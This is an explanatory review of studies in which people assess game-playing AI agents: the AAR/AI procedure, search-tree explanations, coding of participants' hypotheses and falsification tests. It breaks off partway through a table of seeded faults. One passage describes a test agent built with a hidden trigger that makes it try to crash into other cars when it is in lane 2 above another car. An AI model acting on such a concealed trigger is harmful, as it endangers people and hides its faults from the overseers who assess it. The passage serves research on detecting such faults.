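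Dodge and colleagues suggest a query system that would retrieve every purchase of a given type. In *Beyond Value* (2022), Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues later built a tool with rules for searching the agent's tree. Users could look for suspicious predictions, or check that a prediction stayed the same when it should. The tool helped them find previously unknown flaws, but the users studied were AI experts. Lay assessors might find it much harder to turn a suspicion into a rule.

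Other complaints were about reading the display. One participant could not remember which shape stood for which unit. Another found the boxes so far apart that it took time to look from one to the next. A third wanted to know how many immortals it takes to deal with a baneling, because knowing which unit beats which isn't enough to predict a battle.

### What people did with the interactive tree

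Dodge and colleagues had usable screen recordings of 21 of the 22 participants in the second study. Ten of those 21 participants, five with each version, only panned and zoomed the interactive tree and never saw anything beyond the part that the researchers had chosen to show first.

The published counts cover ten others, again five with each version. "Widening" added one more purchase to the tree, "deepening" opened the future that followed from one of the agent's purchases, and "dragging" moved part of the tree.

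| Version | Widening | Deepening | Dragging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free (shortened) | 155 | Not available | 17 |
| Model-based | 68 | 50 | 2 |

The model-free group, which had a shortened tree, widened it more than twice as often as the model-based group, but could do little else with it. Each widening added one item to the screen and each deepening added five, so the five people in the model-based group, who had the full tree, added 318 items, while the five in the model-free group added 155. A few people accounted for much of this activity, including one who made 46 of the 68 widenings and 20 of the 50 deepenings in the model-based group.

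People mostly opened futures in the agent's order of preference. They opened the second-best purchase 17 times, the third-best 14 times, the fourth-best eight times, the fifth-best three times, and purchases further down the list eight times. Four people opened several of the top futures and then scanned up and down the screen. One participant in the model-free group dragged similar purchases next to each other, apparently to compare them.

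People may still have a use for more information, despite these numbers. Participants had only two minutes with each explanation before the questions began, which is little time to both learn a new display and explore it. The requests for a wider tree also came from the first study, where participants could not widen it. Still, about half of the people who could change the tree left it as it was, so the opening view the researchers chose determined what those people could learn about the agent.

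For the experiment, Khanna and colleagues removed the option to add to the tree. Participants could only move around it and collapse parts of it. The researchers wanted everyone to work from the same explanations so that the results would be easier to compare. They also gave participants between 10 and 40 minutes at each decision. The researchers had already chosen a part of the tree that contained the faults, which made the task less realistic, because an assessor with a new agent would first have to find where to look.

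## How assessors form hypotheses

A player who watches the agent buy banelings learns what it did in one round. To decide when to rely on the agent, the player needs a hypothesis, a claim about how it chooses that covers rounds the player hasn't seen. In the inner loop, assessors make such claims in stages, first by predicting and then by answering two "why" questions. The fullest record of their answers comes from the first AAR/AI study, by Mai and colleagues, which the group later called Study One.

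### Study One

Each of the 11 students spent up to two hours alone with a researcher and received $20. They thought aloud as they worked, and the researcher took them through the inner loop eight times. Only 46% of the students had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours, the minimum in the group's later experiment. Mai and colleagues warn that some may have known too little about such games to judge the agent.

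Two researchers coded the answers, meaning they sorted them into categories. Most of the categories came from Brian Lim and Anind Dey, who had studied what people want to know about software that adapts to its user's situation. *How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017) had already used a version of the list on StarCraft commentators, adding a category for judgements of how good an action was.

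The two researchers separately coded the same 20% of the answers. They measured their agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of codes both people assigned by the number that at least one of them assigned. If one researcher marks a remark as "inputs" and "why did" and the other marks it only as "inputs", they agree on one code out of two, or 50%. Their agreement was 76.4%, slightly below the 80% that Mai and colleagues consider good. They then divided the remaining answers between them.

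They used different categories for the closing interview and agreed on 82.4% of a 21% sample. The largest group of interview comments, 16 of 41, was about how many options the search tree should contain.

One person therefore coded most of the answers, using categories that the two researchers had disagreed on fairly often. Large differences between categories probably reflect what participants said, but a difference of a few codes could come from the coding.

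### From a guess to an explanation

Once people have seen a purchase, they can usually think of a good reason for it. Predicting the purchase before the replay makes this harder. One participant expected the agent to "probably buy another baneling" to counter the enemy's marines. That guess rests on a theory that the agent responds to whatever the enemy has built. If the agent then buys immortals, which might have seemed just as sensible without the prediction, the participant has a reason to doubt the theory.

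Some assessors make weaker predictions. Another participant noticed that the agent's two nexuses had almost the same health, reasoned that the enemy would have to concentrate on one, and concluded that "we have to use minerals to buy immortal here". This is partly a forecast about the enemy and partly advice to the agent, whose side the participant has taken. If the agent buys something else, the participant learns that it plays differently from what they advised, but they had not claimed to know what it would do.

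The two "why" questions then ask the participant for a cause. One participant answered, "I think the aim of the AI is to increase the number of minerals", and added that the agent would then move on to immortals to do great damage to the nexus. This answer goes well beyond the rounds just played. It attributes an aim and an order of steps to the agent, and it implies that the agent will buy pylons early and immortals late, which later rounds could contradict.

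Mai and colleagues cite this answer as an example of self-explanation, in which learners work out an explanation for themselves. They connect it to a 1989 study in which the psychologist Michelene Chi and colleagues observed students learning from worked examples. The good students explained the material to themselves, while the poor ones relied heavily on the examples and struggled to explain them. That could just mean that better students explain more. A 1998 study by Alexander Renkl and colleagues is closer to AAR/AI because the researchers prompted people to explain. Prompting helped learners acquire knowledge they could transfer, and those who knew little about the topic benefited.

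*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, similarly concludes that deliberate self-explanation improves learning, whether people do it spontaneously or an instructor asks for it. Self-explanation also helps counter the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. This matters for AAR/AI because an assessor who has watched 20 rounds may feel familiar with the agent but be unable to explain its actions.

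Mai and colleagues report seeing the same benefit that Renkl and colleagues found. Their evidence is that participants with little gaming experience got through the questions comfortably and formed their own explanations. But Renkl and colleagues studied whether explaining helps people learn more, and Study One did not test what its participants had learned. A student explaining a textbook problem can also check the result against the solution, but an assessor can't use the search tree to check an explanation of the agent's aims, because the tree shows only the agent's options and estimates.

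Self-explanation also depends on the information people have. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) describes a "self-explanation scorecard" that sorts the information an AI system provides into levels. Surface features help little by themselves. Examples of success connect an abstract process to particular cases, decision logic helps people see why an outcome occurred, and failures help them see the system's limits. Participants in Study One had information from several of these levels, because the tree contained decision logic and the replay included both good rounds and a final defeat.

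Two participants' explanations in the second study differ in how easily an assessor could check them. One participant wrote that the agent did not seem to consider destroying the bottom nexus "to be an avenue to victory". An assessor could settle that by looking at the outcome bars. Another wrote that the agent planned to distract the enemy in the bottom lane. Nothing in the tree corresponds to a distraction, so this explanation could fit almost any purchase the agent made.

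Stopping the game at intervals may itself encourage people to explain. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, showed nine people videos of a simulated agent learning to cross a frozen lake and asked them to comment on how it was learning. People who saw the videos in short clips made about three times as many statements as those who saw them whole. With nine people, this is only weak evidence, and more statements may include more wrong ones.

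### Reflection on one's own thinking

The questions also led some participants to think about their own reasoning (metacognition). One said the questions had prompted them to consider whether the agent was thinking in the long or short term, and then "made me think was my own decision better". Another found it useful to "evaluate myself where I was at" before going on to the next stage. In the second study, a participant admitted that they couldn't notice all the possible changes at a decision point.

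That last remark is useful to an assessor because it concerns the reliability of the assessment. Someone who knows they can miss a purchase has a reason to replay the round before blaming the agent. Mai and colleagues attribute the reflection to the combination of the questions, the tree and the participants' active role. They do not report how often it occurred or whether it changed anyone's verdict.

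One participant thought the tree "made predicting its next move easier". Study One could have tested this, since 11 people predicting at eight stops should have produced 88 predictions to compare with the actual purchases in the replay. Mai and colleagues do not report how many predictions were right.

### Wider perspectives or echoes of the questions

The researchers assigned 750 codes to the answers to five of the questions. The code "what" covers facts about the game, "what could happen" covers possible or future events, and "how to" covers rules, advice and strategy. "Inputs" are roughly the information that goes into a decision, "outputs" are what comes out of it, and "model" is how the agent works in general.

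| Question | What | What could happen | How to | Judgement | Why did | Why didn't | Inputs | Model | Outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What should happen in the next three rounds? | 2 | 71 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 6 | 2 | 122 |
| What actually happened? | 13 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 18 | 2 | 53 | 12 | 74 | 186 |
| Why did the rounds go that way? | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 32 | 2 | 24 | 31 | 30 | 131 |
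| Why did the agent do what it did? | 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 55 | 1 | 60 | 27 | 36 | 197 |
| What changes would you make? | 3 | 8 | 56 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 38 | 3 | 2 | 114 |
| Total | 22 | 99 | 85 | 10 | 107 | 5 | 199 | 79 | 144 | 750 |

Mai and colleagues conclude that each question led people to look at the agent differently, and they consider this diversity a particular strength of AAR/AI. They cite research suggesting that diverse perspectives help solve problems, but acknowledge that most of it is about teams, where the perspectives belong to different people. One person answering five questions may bring the same mistaken assumption to all five.

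A simpler reading is that people's answers followed the wording of the questions. When asked what should happen next, they often talked about what could happen (71 of 122 codes), and when asked what they would change, they often talked about how to play (56 of 114). In the longer journal account of the study, Dodge and colleagues concede that the wording "may explain some of this result" and describe the match between the prediction question and its answers as almost a match of syntax. They do not mention this concession in their letter on the whole series of studies, where they present the diversity of perspectives as the first of three key findings.

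Echoing accounts for 301 codes in the table, or 40% of the total, if "what could happen" echoes the first question, "what" and "outputs" the second, "why did" both of the "why" questions, and "how to" the last. The largest category, "inputs", echoes none of the questions. It appears often in answers about what happened, which Dodge and colleagues suggest could be because people were working out causes and effects.

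However, "inputs" made up between 18% and 33% of the codes for every question, so the questions can hardly have led people to mention them. The "model" category is better evidence for the group's reading. People rarely described how the agent works in general when they predicted its moves or proposed changes, but 58 of the 79 "model" codes came from the two "why" questions. A hypothesis about the agent requires such a general account, though neither question asks for one. Answers to the question about what happened also included 18 "why did" codes, so some participants had begun to explain the game before the researcher asked them to.

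People seem to discuss causes less often when they aren't asked "why" questions. Dodge, Penney and colleagues coded 1,024 remarks by professional StarCraft commentators and found that only 27 explained why a player had done something. Penney and colleagues let pairs of players study a supposed AI on their own. More than 70% of the questions the players asked aloud were about what was happening, and 10% were about why something had or hadn't happened, compared with 27% in the answers to the two "why" questions of Study One.

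These comparisons are loose. Commentators have to keep up with a live match, and Penney and colleagues counted questions, while Mai and colleagues counted answers. Study One also had an "outputs" category, which probably included many remarks that the other two studies would have coded as "what". Still, all three sets of figures fit the idea that people explain more when someone asks them to. Echoing can therefore be useful if the question gets an assessor to consider something they would otherwise have skipped. To show a lasting change in perspective, the researchers would have had to give the same people another game without the questions and see whether they still looked for causes.

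Hilpert and colleagues had the same difficulty. They asked nine participants what was going on "in the brain of the agent", and later acknowledged that this wording may have encouraged people to describe the agent in human terms. They identified four themes in the answers: the agent's goals, its knowledge, its decisions and its way of learning. A second study, with 34 people, used less humanlike robots but required participants to write about each theme by name. The answers were much more detailed, but they could not show which themes people would have thought of unprompted.

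The table also omits the two questions about whether the participant would let the agent decide. Most judgements would presumably appear in the answers to those questions, which may explain why only ten of the 750 codes are judgements, surprisingly few for a method of assessment.

### How high the answers climbed

Mai and colleagues also compared the answers with Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of six levels of learning that teachers use. They adapted each level to the task of understanding an agent:

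| Level | What it meant in Study One |
|---|---|
| 1. Remembering | Recalling the rules of the game or what a unit does |
| 2. Understanding | Making sense of that information |
| 3. Applying | Using the agent's explanation to interpret the game |
| 4. Analysing | Working out the agent's problems and how to solve them |
| 5. Evaluating | Judging whether to let the agent decide in this or similar situations |
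| 6. Creating | Generalising about the agent or recommending different behaviour |

All 11 participants reached the "evaluating" level at least once, and all but one reached "creating". Mai and colleagues care most about evaluation, because it is the assessor's job.

The procedure almost guarantees this result. Anyone who gives a reason in step 6 for letting or not letting the agent decide counts as evaluating it, and anyone who recommends a change there counts as creating. Each person had eight opportunities to reach each level and needed only one. Mai and colleagues also don't report an agreement rate for this classification, and some of their examples fit poorly. For instance, their example of "applying" is a participant saying they liked the diagram because they could draw their own conclusions from it, which expresses an opinion of the explanation rather than using it.

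The levels also do not depend on whether a statement is true. In one of the two examples for "evaluating", a participant praises the agent for producing banelings in both lanes. In the other, a participant blames the agent's defeat on building too many banelings in the top lane. They may have been describing different rounds, so both could be right, but both statements would count as evaluation even if the agent had lost for some other reason. Similarly, a participant who recommended saving a few minerals every round reached the "creating" level, although nobody checked whether this would have helped the agent.

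A sophisticated hypothesis can easily be false. One person in the first study by Hilpert and colleagues thought the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its rewards did not include safety. In Study One, some participants were sure that the agent had long-term plans, but it looked only two rounds ahead and could not have had them. Dodge and colleagues accept that their task measures the depth and breadth of people's mental models and "says little to nothing about their accuracy or usefulness".

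### What participants thought of the procedure

Most of the comments on the procedure were favourable. One participant said it "kept it more organized, and therefore, more logical", which gave the paper its title. Another said the questions "directed me towards what I should be paying attention to", and a third said that breaking the questions down had helped them follow the game. A fourth thought there was too much information but said the procedure had still helped. Only one of the 11 said it had not helped, explaining that their experience of strategy games was enough to understand the agent.

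The complaints were about repetition and the index cards. One participant said that "some of this stuff kind of repeats". Another saw little need for written notes, being "fairly confident in my ability to remember what occurred", while a third liked looking back at the bad points on earlier cards. The first two were also the experienced players who had criticised the agent's estimates most sharply. The procedure may suit less experienced people better, which would fit the finding of Renkl and colleagues, but two people are too few to establish this.

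Mai and colleagues suggest reducing the repetition by letting assessors choose where to pause, as the players did in the study by Penney and colleagues. This would give assessors more control, but those players missed much that mattered to them.

The praise is weak evidence that the procedure works. The researcher who had just led the session asked whether "the process of the questions I asked you" had helped, and it is awkward to say no to that person. More generally, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) concludes that people's opinions about trust, preference and understanding can be a poor guide to whether an explanation helps. In its experiments, people made decisions with the help of simulated AIs and then compared the AIs on these measures. Participants in Study One also asked for far fewer clarifications late in a session than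 at the start. Mai and colleagues could not tell whether the participants had understood the explanations by then or had given up.

In the second study, 15 of the 22 participants completed a standard workload questionnaire. Median mental demand was 14.5 with the shortened tree and 11 with the full one, and median effort was 15.5 and 13. Median frustration was 3 with the shortened tree and 9 with the full one, so the full tree seems to have been less demanding but more frustrating. Both groups followed AAR/AI, so comparing their scores cannot test whether the procedure saves people effort, which was one of the researchers' reasons for introducing it.

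Study One had no control group, so it cannot show that AAR/AI caused the hypotheses. The same students might have come up with them after watching the replay and reading the tree on their own. The study can show that people without AI training are able to answer the questions and produce hypotheses about an agent, and where they get stuck or bored, which was useful for designing the next version. All the students watched the same game, which the agent lost, so some of their ideas about its weaknesses may apply only to that game. To measure what the questions contribute, researchers need a second group that sees the same game and tree without the questions, and a list of known faults against which to score both groups.

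## How assessors test and revise hypotheses

An assessor can't learn much from a hypothesis about the agent without comparing it with something that could prove it wrong. AAR/AI allows three such comparisons, and a mismatch means something different in each. Assessors can compare their own prediction with the agent's purchase, the agent's prediction with what happens in the game, and one part of the search tree with another.

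Mai and colleagues describe this work in terms from the philosopher Karl Popper. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, much of his early work concerns the problem of demarcation, or how to tell scientific claims from other kinds. He answered that a scientific theory must rule something out, so that an observation could prove it false. One counterexample can refute a general claim, even though no number of agreeing cases can prove it.

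Mai and colleagues treat the search tree as the agent's theory of how the game could go, and they say the assessor's mission is to evaluate the theory's falsifiability. But a theory is falsifiable if anything could refute it, and here that depends largely on what the researchers chose to display, so the assessor's job is more precisely to try to refute the theory.

### The assessor's prediction against the agent's action

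Suppose an assessor believes that the agent always responds to marines with banelings in the same lane. The enemy adds marines in the top lane, so the assessor predicts banelings there, but the agent buys an immortal building in the bottom lane. The belief is false as stated, and the assessor might revise it by adding "unless the agent is close to winning in the other lane". Because that exception was made to fit this round, only a later round can test it.

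In the group's controlled experiment, Khanna and colleagues asked for predictions that were easy to check. Before each replay, participants wrote down which lane the agent would build in and whether it would buy any marines, banelings, immortals or a pylon. That allows 30 answers, counting a pylon alone and no purchase at all, so a blind guess is unlikely to be fully correct. The researchers said they asked for predictions to get people actively working out the agent's reasoning.

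Comparing a prediction with what the agent does tests how well the assessor understands the agent, not how well the agent plays. An assessor who correctly predicts a blunder has understood the agent, even though it played badly. People easily confuse the two. One participant in the group's second study found it helpful to compare the agent's choices with their own to see which were stronger, but this assesses the agent's play rather than the participant's understanding of it.

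### The agent's prediction against the game

One participant in the first study checked the paper tree item by item and found that the enemy had bought the two marines and the baneling that the tree showed. A participant in the second study wrote that a prediction about marines was wrong and later that another prediction was correct.

These checks are less simple than they look, because the tree shows the enemy's most damaging purchase, not the one it is expected to make. If the enemy does something else, the round does not show that the predicted state was wrong, because the prediction assumed the purchase in the tree.

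Suppose the agent buys banelings in the top lane, and the tree pairs this with an enemy purchase of marines in the bottom lane. In the replay, the enemy instead buys marines in the top lane. An assessor with the interactive tree could add that reply and read the state the agent predicted for it. If the predicted state has three surviving banelings and the replay has none, the transition function predicted the battle badly. A single mismatch could be bad luck, since fights are partly random, but several in the same direction would be hard to explain by chance. If the agent's search left out the enemy's actual purchase, the action ranking had discarded a reply that mattered.

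Assessors can also compare the agent's estimates from one round to the next, even when the enemy doesn't follow the tree. Minimax assumes the worst reply the agent considered, so the estimate for a purchase should be a lower bound on the estimate one round later. If the agent rates its purchase at 60% and its best option one round later at only 45%, either the fighting went unusually badly or the earlier estimate was too high. The assessor still has to find out whether the agent overlooked a reply, mispredicted a state or scored one wrongly.

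The tree diagram comes from the agent's own calculation, so when a prediction in it turns out to be false, the agent was wrong and the diagram has revealed the error. Some people blamed the diagram instead. A participant in Study One noticed that the information "didn't always line up with what occurred" and concluded that it gave a false belief about what the AI was doing.

### One part of the tree against another

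In an example from round 8 of the game that Khanna and colleagues used, the agent predicts that if it buys one marine building, it has a more than 99% chance of winning, by destroying the enemy's top nexus. In the next row, it predicts that if it buys two, it has a 0.1% chance, because it would lose its own bottom nexus. Khanna and colleagues call such different outcomes from such similar purchases impossible. The game's rules don't strictly forbid them, but one more 50-mineral building could hardly turn a near-certain win into a near-certain loss.

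An assessor can't tell from a contradiction alone which of two estimates is wrong. Here the other rows show which one is, because they all forecast the same win in the top lane. The leaf evaluation had in effect swapped the two sides' chances in the row that disagreed.

The assessor can make this comparison without a replay, and neither luck nor the enemy's choices affect the result. But a tree can be consistent and still wrong throughout. If the agent overrates immortals in every branch, its estimates will agree with one another, and the assessor can find the error only by checking them against what happens in the game.

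### Study Two

Study Two by Dodge and colleagues shows which of these comparisons people make when they see more or less of the tree. The researchers recruited 22 participants at Oregon State University using the same criteria as in Study One and randomly assigned them to the full, model-based explanation or the shortened, model-free one. Participants worked in sessions of up to five people and wrote their answers instead of thinking aloud.

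All participants reviewed the same seven decision points, in rounds 6, 7, 11, 17, 20, 26 and 36, which the researchers chose for their large effects on the outcome. The agent won this game in round 37, whereas it had lost the game in Study One. At each decision point, participants had four minutes to write a prediction. They then watched the replay, spent two minutes with the explanation and had four more minutes for the questions. Opening the explanation required a code that the researcher read out, so nobody could look at it early.

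Because participants had already seen the replay, they read the agent's predictions knowing what had happened. This made false predictions easy to notice, but it may also have made reasonable predictions look foolish.

The researchers kept only the answers that clearly drew on the explanation, rather than on the game or the participant's own knowledge, and sorted them into three categories. Observations are descriptions of what the explanation contains, inferences are claims about the agent that go beyond the explanation, and bug reports are complaints that the agent's reasoning is flawed or the explanation is confusing.

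| Statement | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 7 | 23 |
| Inference | 9 | 16 |
| Bug report | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 48 |

People with the full tree made more than twice as many statements informed by the explanation. They made more comments of every kind, with the largest increase in plain observations. Bug reports made up about a fifth of the statements in both groups (20% and 19%), so the full tree did not make people more inclined to criticise.

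The gap may be partly due to how easily the researchers could recognise statements that drew on the tree. A remark about a marine the agent predicts for the next round can only have come from the full tree. But a participant with the shortened tree who mentioned the agent's purchase could have seen it in the replay, so the researchers may have left that remark out.

The published totals are also hard to reconcile. Dodge and colleagues count 132 responses, which is 22 people times six questions, but with seven decision points there should have been 924. Perhaps they combined each person's seven answers to a question into one response, but they also plot the statements by decision point. They report that 50 responses passed the filter, yet the table adds up to 68. This would make sense if one response could contain several kinds of statement, though they don't say so. Two researchers separately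 coded 44% of the material, more than usual, to include enough of the rare categories, and agreed on 81.2%.

Dodge and colleagues did not run a statistical test of the difference between the groups because they considered the study too small and narrow for a meaningful comparison. A test that treated the 68 statements as independent would also be misleading, because a few talkative people can produce many of them. The counts describe what these 22 people wrote, and another 22 could produce a noticeably different table.

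### Disagreeing with a move and refuting a prediction

The bug reports differed in content as well as number. All four from the model-free group were about the agent's strategy. In one, the participant asked why the agent did not commit to destroying an already weak nexus, and in the other three, participants objected that it had left minerals unspent in round 36. Nobody in this group reported a bug until near the end of the task.

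The agent's decision to leave money unspent in round 36, which drew complaints, may have been harmless. The agent won a round later, so new buildings would have had almost no time to produce anything. If its chance of winning was about the same whatever it bought, it had no reason to spend the money, though leaving it unused looks careless to a player.

Participants with the shortened tree could object to little besides strategy. They could say they would have bought something else, but they had no predicted battle to compare with the replay.

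They still had some way to test the agent, though. The contradiction between 99% and 0.1% in round 8 would also be visible in a shortened tree, since both figures belong to purchases at the first level. A model-free explanation can reveal conflicting estimates, but not whether they conflict because the agent predicted a state badly or scored one badly.

Some participants with the full tree also complained about unspent minerals, but others disputed particular predictions. One wrote that the agent had strengthened the bottom lane "assuming an attack", but the attack came in the top lane. Another wrote that the agent had bought banelings to counter the marines it expected, but the enemy sent both marines and banelings. A third found that the agent had predicted the wrong number of marines. Dodge and colleagues conclude that model-based explanations let people falsify parts of the agent's reasoning,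 though the seven examples they quote come from only three people.

Several of these examples are weaker refutations than Dodge and colleagues suggest. The agent prepared for an attack in the bottom lane because it rated that attack as the most dangerous. Minimax would have made it do so even if it had considered an attack in the top lane more likely, so the attack that came in the top lane did not contradict the agent's calculations. The same participant made a better point by noticing that the agent "keeps assuming" an attack in the bottom lane. If the enemy repeatedly does more damage in the top lane, the agent is probably misjudging which attack is worst, and the leaf evaluation would be a good place to look for the error.

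The full tree therefore gave people something definite to check, which is an advantage over a list of values. But checking it properly requires knowing what the enemy's move in the tree stands for. A tutorial could explain that in a sentence or two and have participants practise on a round where the enemy departs from the tree.

People given the full tree reported more frustration on the workload questionnaire than those given the shortened one, possibly because of the extra material, but they also reported less mental demand and effort. The other ratings hardly differed. Median time pressure was 13 in both groups, and people rated their own performance at 14 with the full tree and 13.5 with the shortened one. Physical demand was low in both groups (3 and 1).

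Dodge and colleagues had not expected the result for frustration. They suggest it reflects unhelpful work, such as hunting through a display. But participants rated how "insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed, and annoyed" they felt, and watching an agent repeat an apparent mistake could also be irritating. The two groups gave 15 answers in total, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Testing without a record of revision

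The AAR/AI studies are much better records of how people tested the agent than of how they changed their minds. To study revision, a researcher needs to know what the assessor believed before and after a test, and what the test showed. Knowing the right answer also helps, since people can revise a good hypothesis into a bad one.

Study One came closest to recording when participants revised their opinions. At eight stops, participants said whether they would let the agent make that category of decision, so a change from yes to no would have marked a revision. But the published counts omit those answers, and Study Two dropped the question. The participant who called one prediction wrong and a later one correct carried out two tests, but we don't learn what they concluded about the agent from them.

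In the controlled experiment, AAR/AI participants worked through the tree one row at a time. They could look back at a finished row but could not change what they had reported, even if a later row helped them understand it better. Participants could mark a report as "never mind", and some labelled a suspicious spot as not a problem after all. These small signs of revision concern single spots in the tree rather than general beliefs about how the agent plays.

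### Letting people ask for the evidence

Better evidence on how assessors revise hypotheses comes from *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025), which describes a tool that lets people search recordings of an agent's behaviour. The agent in the studies drives a car on a simulated highway. Users choose from menus how a clip should start, how it should end and what should hold or change in between. For example, they might ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The menus allow 30,000 different requests. The program translates each request into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and finds matching clips in its library.

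To test whether this helps people find a fault, Amitai and colleagues built an agent with a hidden trigger. It drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, then tried to collide with other cars. Thirteen graduate students watched two videos of this and suggested what the trigger might be. Eight then checked their ideas with ASQ-IT. The other five had a fixed series of 40 clips from HIGHLIGHTS, a program that selects a varied set of moments it ranks as important.

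Participants scored three points for naming the exact trigger, two for including it among several hypotheses, one for a partly correct answer and none for an unrelated one. Their final answer had to be a single hypothesis.

| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | Fixed clips (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested the exact trigger after two videos | 2 | 4 |
| Revised their hypotheses | 6 | 1 |
| Gave the exact trigger as the final answer | 4 | 1 |
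| Average score before checking | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score after checking | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Average number of clips watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

Of the six ASQ-IT users who revised their hypotheses, four improved their score and two kept the same score. The one person with fixed clips who revised a hypothesis ended with a lower score. Three of the four people in that group who had suggested the exact trigger replaced it with a more general answer that was only partly right.

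Participant A7 improved the most. A7 first thought the car was speeding up to catch others ahead of it, but after nine requests and 72 clips, A7 had dropped this theory and found the exact trigger.

Another participant, A3, began with two hypotheses about when the car lost control: when it was above another car in lane 2, or when it was above another car in any lane. A3 first asked for clips of the car above another in lane 2, and saw it lose control. A3 then asked for clips without specifying a lane, but most came from lane 2 and could not distinguish the two hypotheses, so A3 asked for clips that started in lane 3 and ended in lane 4. A3 also considered whether being in lane 2 was enough by itself, asked for clips of that, and rejected the idea. A3 settled on the first hypothesis, with more confidence than before. A3 was one of the four participants who improved, but did so by ruling out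 alternatives to a hypothesis that was right from the start.

### Why choosing the evidence helps

People tend to look for cases that fit what they already believe. Psychologists call this a positive test strategy, and *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) traces how it can mislead. The classic demonstration is Peter Wason's 1960 experiment, which *Failing to Falsify* (2026) describes. Participants had to work out a rule about sets of three numbers by proposing sets and hearing whether each one fitted. The rule was that the numbers increase. Someone who thinks they must go up in twos will try 10, 12, 14 and then 5, 7, 9, and hear "yes" every time. To discover the mistake, they have to try a set that breaks their supposed rule, such as 1, 2, 7, and hear that it fits too.

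Looking for agreeing cases isn't always wrong. *Failing to Falsify* notes that such a test can refute a hypothesis that is broader than the true rule. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), which studies language models in similar guessing games, finds that testing cases outside the hypothesis is the uniquely best strategy only when the hypothesis is narrower than the truth. The faulty driver shows the difference:

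| Hypothesis about the trigger | Compared with the truth | A clip that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Above another car, in any lane | Too broad | Above a car in lane 3, driving normally |
| In lane 2 | Too broad | In lane 2 with no car below, driving normally |
| Above a car in lane 2 just after changing lanes | Too narrow | Above a car in lane 2 without changing lanes, trying to crash |

In each case, one particular kind of clip settles the question, while any number of others may not. ASQ-IT users could request that kind of clip. People with the fixed series had to wait for it, and HIGHLIGHTS tended to choose moments close to crashes, where normal driving is rare. One person in the fixed-series group said that even 100 videos of the behaviour would not help "because I need to refute". Three people in this group drifted towards broader answers, possibly because they saw too little normal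 driving to rule those answers out. The group watched more clips on average than the ASQ-IT users, so a shortage of clips was not the problem.

Users who choose which clips to watch can still test their hypotheses poorly. One ASQ-IT user became more confident in an answer that was only partly right, which Amitai and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. Users can also misunderstand what their requests do. During an earlier task, A3 required the car to end in lane 1, hoping to see whether it could get there or would crash. But a request only selects from existing recordings, so A3's request excluded any clips in which the car failed to reach that lane.

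The comparison is somewhat uneven because the fixed-clip group started with better hypotheses, so it had less room to improve and more to lose. The scoring made this worse, because nobody could keep a score of two once they had to choose a single answer. Four exact answers out of eight against one out of five is encouraging, but Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that 13 people is a small sample. The sessions are better evidence of how people revise their hypotheses than of how much the tool improves their answers.

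All the participants had also taken a course in AI or machine learning, so they were not lay assessors. Amitai and colleagues tested the menus separately on 40 people recruited online, and analysed the answers of 38. About 90% answered correctly on four of six questions about matching requests to clips or descriptions. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or misunderstanding the conditions on the middle of a clip. So people without training can use such a tool, but it is still unknown whether they would use it to refute their own ideas.

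An AAR/AI assessor has much less choice of evidence. The interactive tree lets assessors open more of the agent's predictions, but they all watch the same recorded game and stop at points the researchers chose. An assessor who suspects that the agent neglects a lane under attack by massed marines needs to see other rounds with massed marines, including rounds where the agent is winning, and one game may contain only a few. A searchable library of Tug of War games would let the assessor look for a round in which the agent defends that lane well.

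## A controlled experiment on finding faults

The first studies of AAR/AI had no comparison group, so they could not show whether the procedure makes people better at judging an agent. To test this, Khanna and colleagues gave 65 strategy gamers without AI training the same replay and search trees, had about half of them use AAR/AI, and counted how many of ten known faults each person found.

### The task

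A coin flip put 33 people in the AAR/AI group and 32 in the control group. The two groups were similar in age, gender and student status.

The researchers had planned to work in a laboratory, but the pandemic closed it, so participants joined by video call from home. *Doing Remote Controlled Studies with Humans*, by Dikkala, Khanna and colleagues, describes how the study was adapted. Sessions had up to seven participants and averaged two. Cameras were off, so the researchers added quiz questions, such as how many objects were on the left of the screen, and watched a live dashboard for signs that someone had stopped working. They excluded one further person who stayed inattentive. They could not control small monitors, bad connections or noisy children, but random assignment should have spread these problems across both groups. Such problems usually hide a real difference between groups rather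 than create a false one.

Each session began with a tutorial of 30 to 40 minutes. The researcher told participants that the agent would lose the game and that their main job was to find "problems" in its actions. The word was deliberately vague, to cover failures as well as faults. Participants who wanted a definition were told, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem." Knowing that the agent would lose probably made both groups more suspicious of it than people would be of an agent they were thinking of using.

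The replay stopped at rounds 8 and 15. At each stop, participants predicted the agent's purchase, watched the round and described what the agent had done. They then opened the search tree, clicked on anything that looked wrong and described it. They could mark a report "definitely", "maybe" or "never mind".

### The ten faults

The faults came from real errors by the agent. According to Lam and colleagues, five of the people who had built the agent and its software spent about four hours looking for flaws in its trees. They collected 13 games the agent had lost and focused on rounds just before its estimated chance of winning suddenly dropped and rounds where the estimates varied sharply between purchases. One tree contained two enemy immortals even though the enemy had no building to produce them.

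Most of these errors were easy to describe in general terms, so the team could write a script to look for more like them. A script found that in four of six lost games, at the decision point just before the loss, the agent had predicted that a nexus would gain health.

Khanna and colleagues used scripts in the same way to collect cases that were objectively wrong, checked them by hand, and chose ten:

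| Fault | Round | What is wrong in the tree | Function at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | One extra marine building turns a near-certain win into a near-certain loss | Leaf evaluation |
| 2 | 8 | The agent has 21 marines in the top lane but only four marine buildings there | Transition |
| 3 | 8 | A badly damaged nexus regains health | Transition |
| 4 | 8 | One new enemy building has produced two immortals | Transition |
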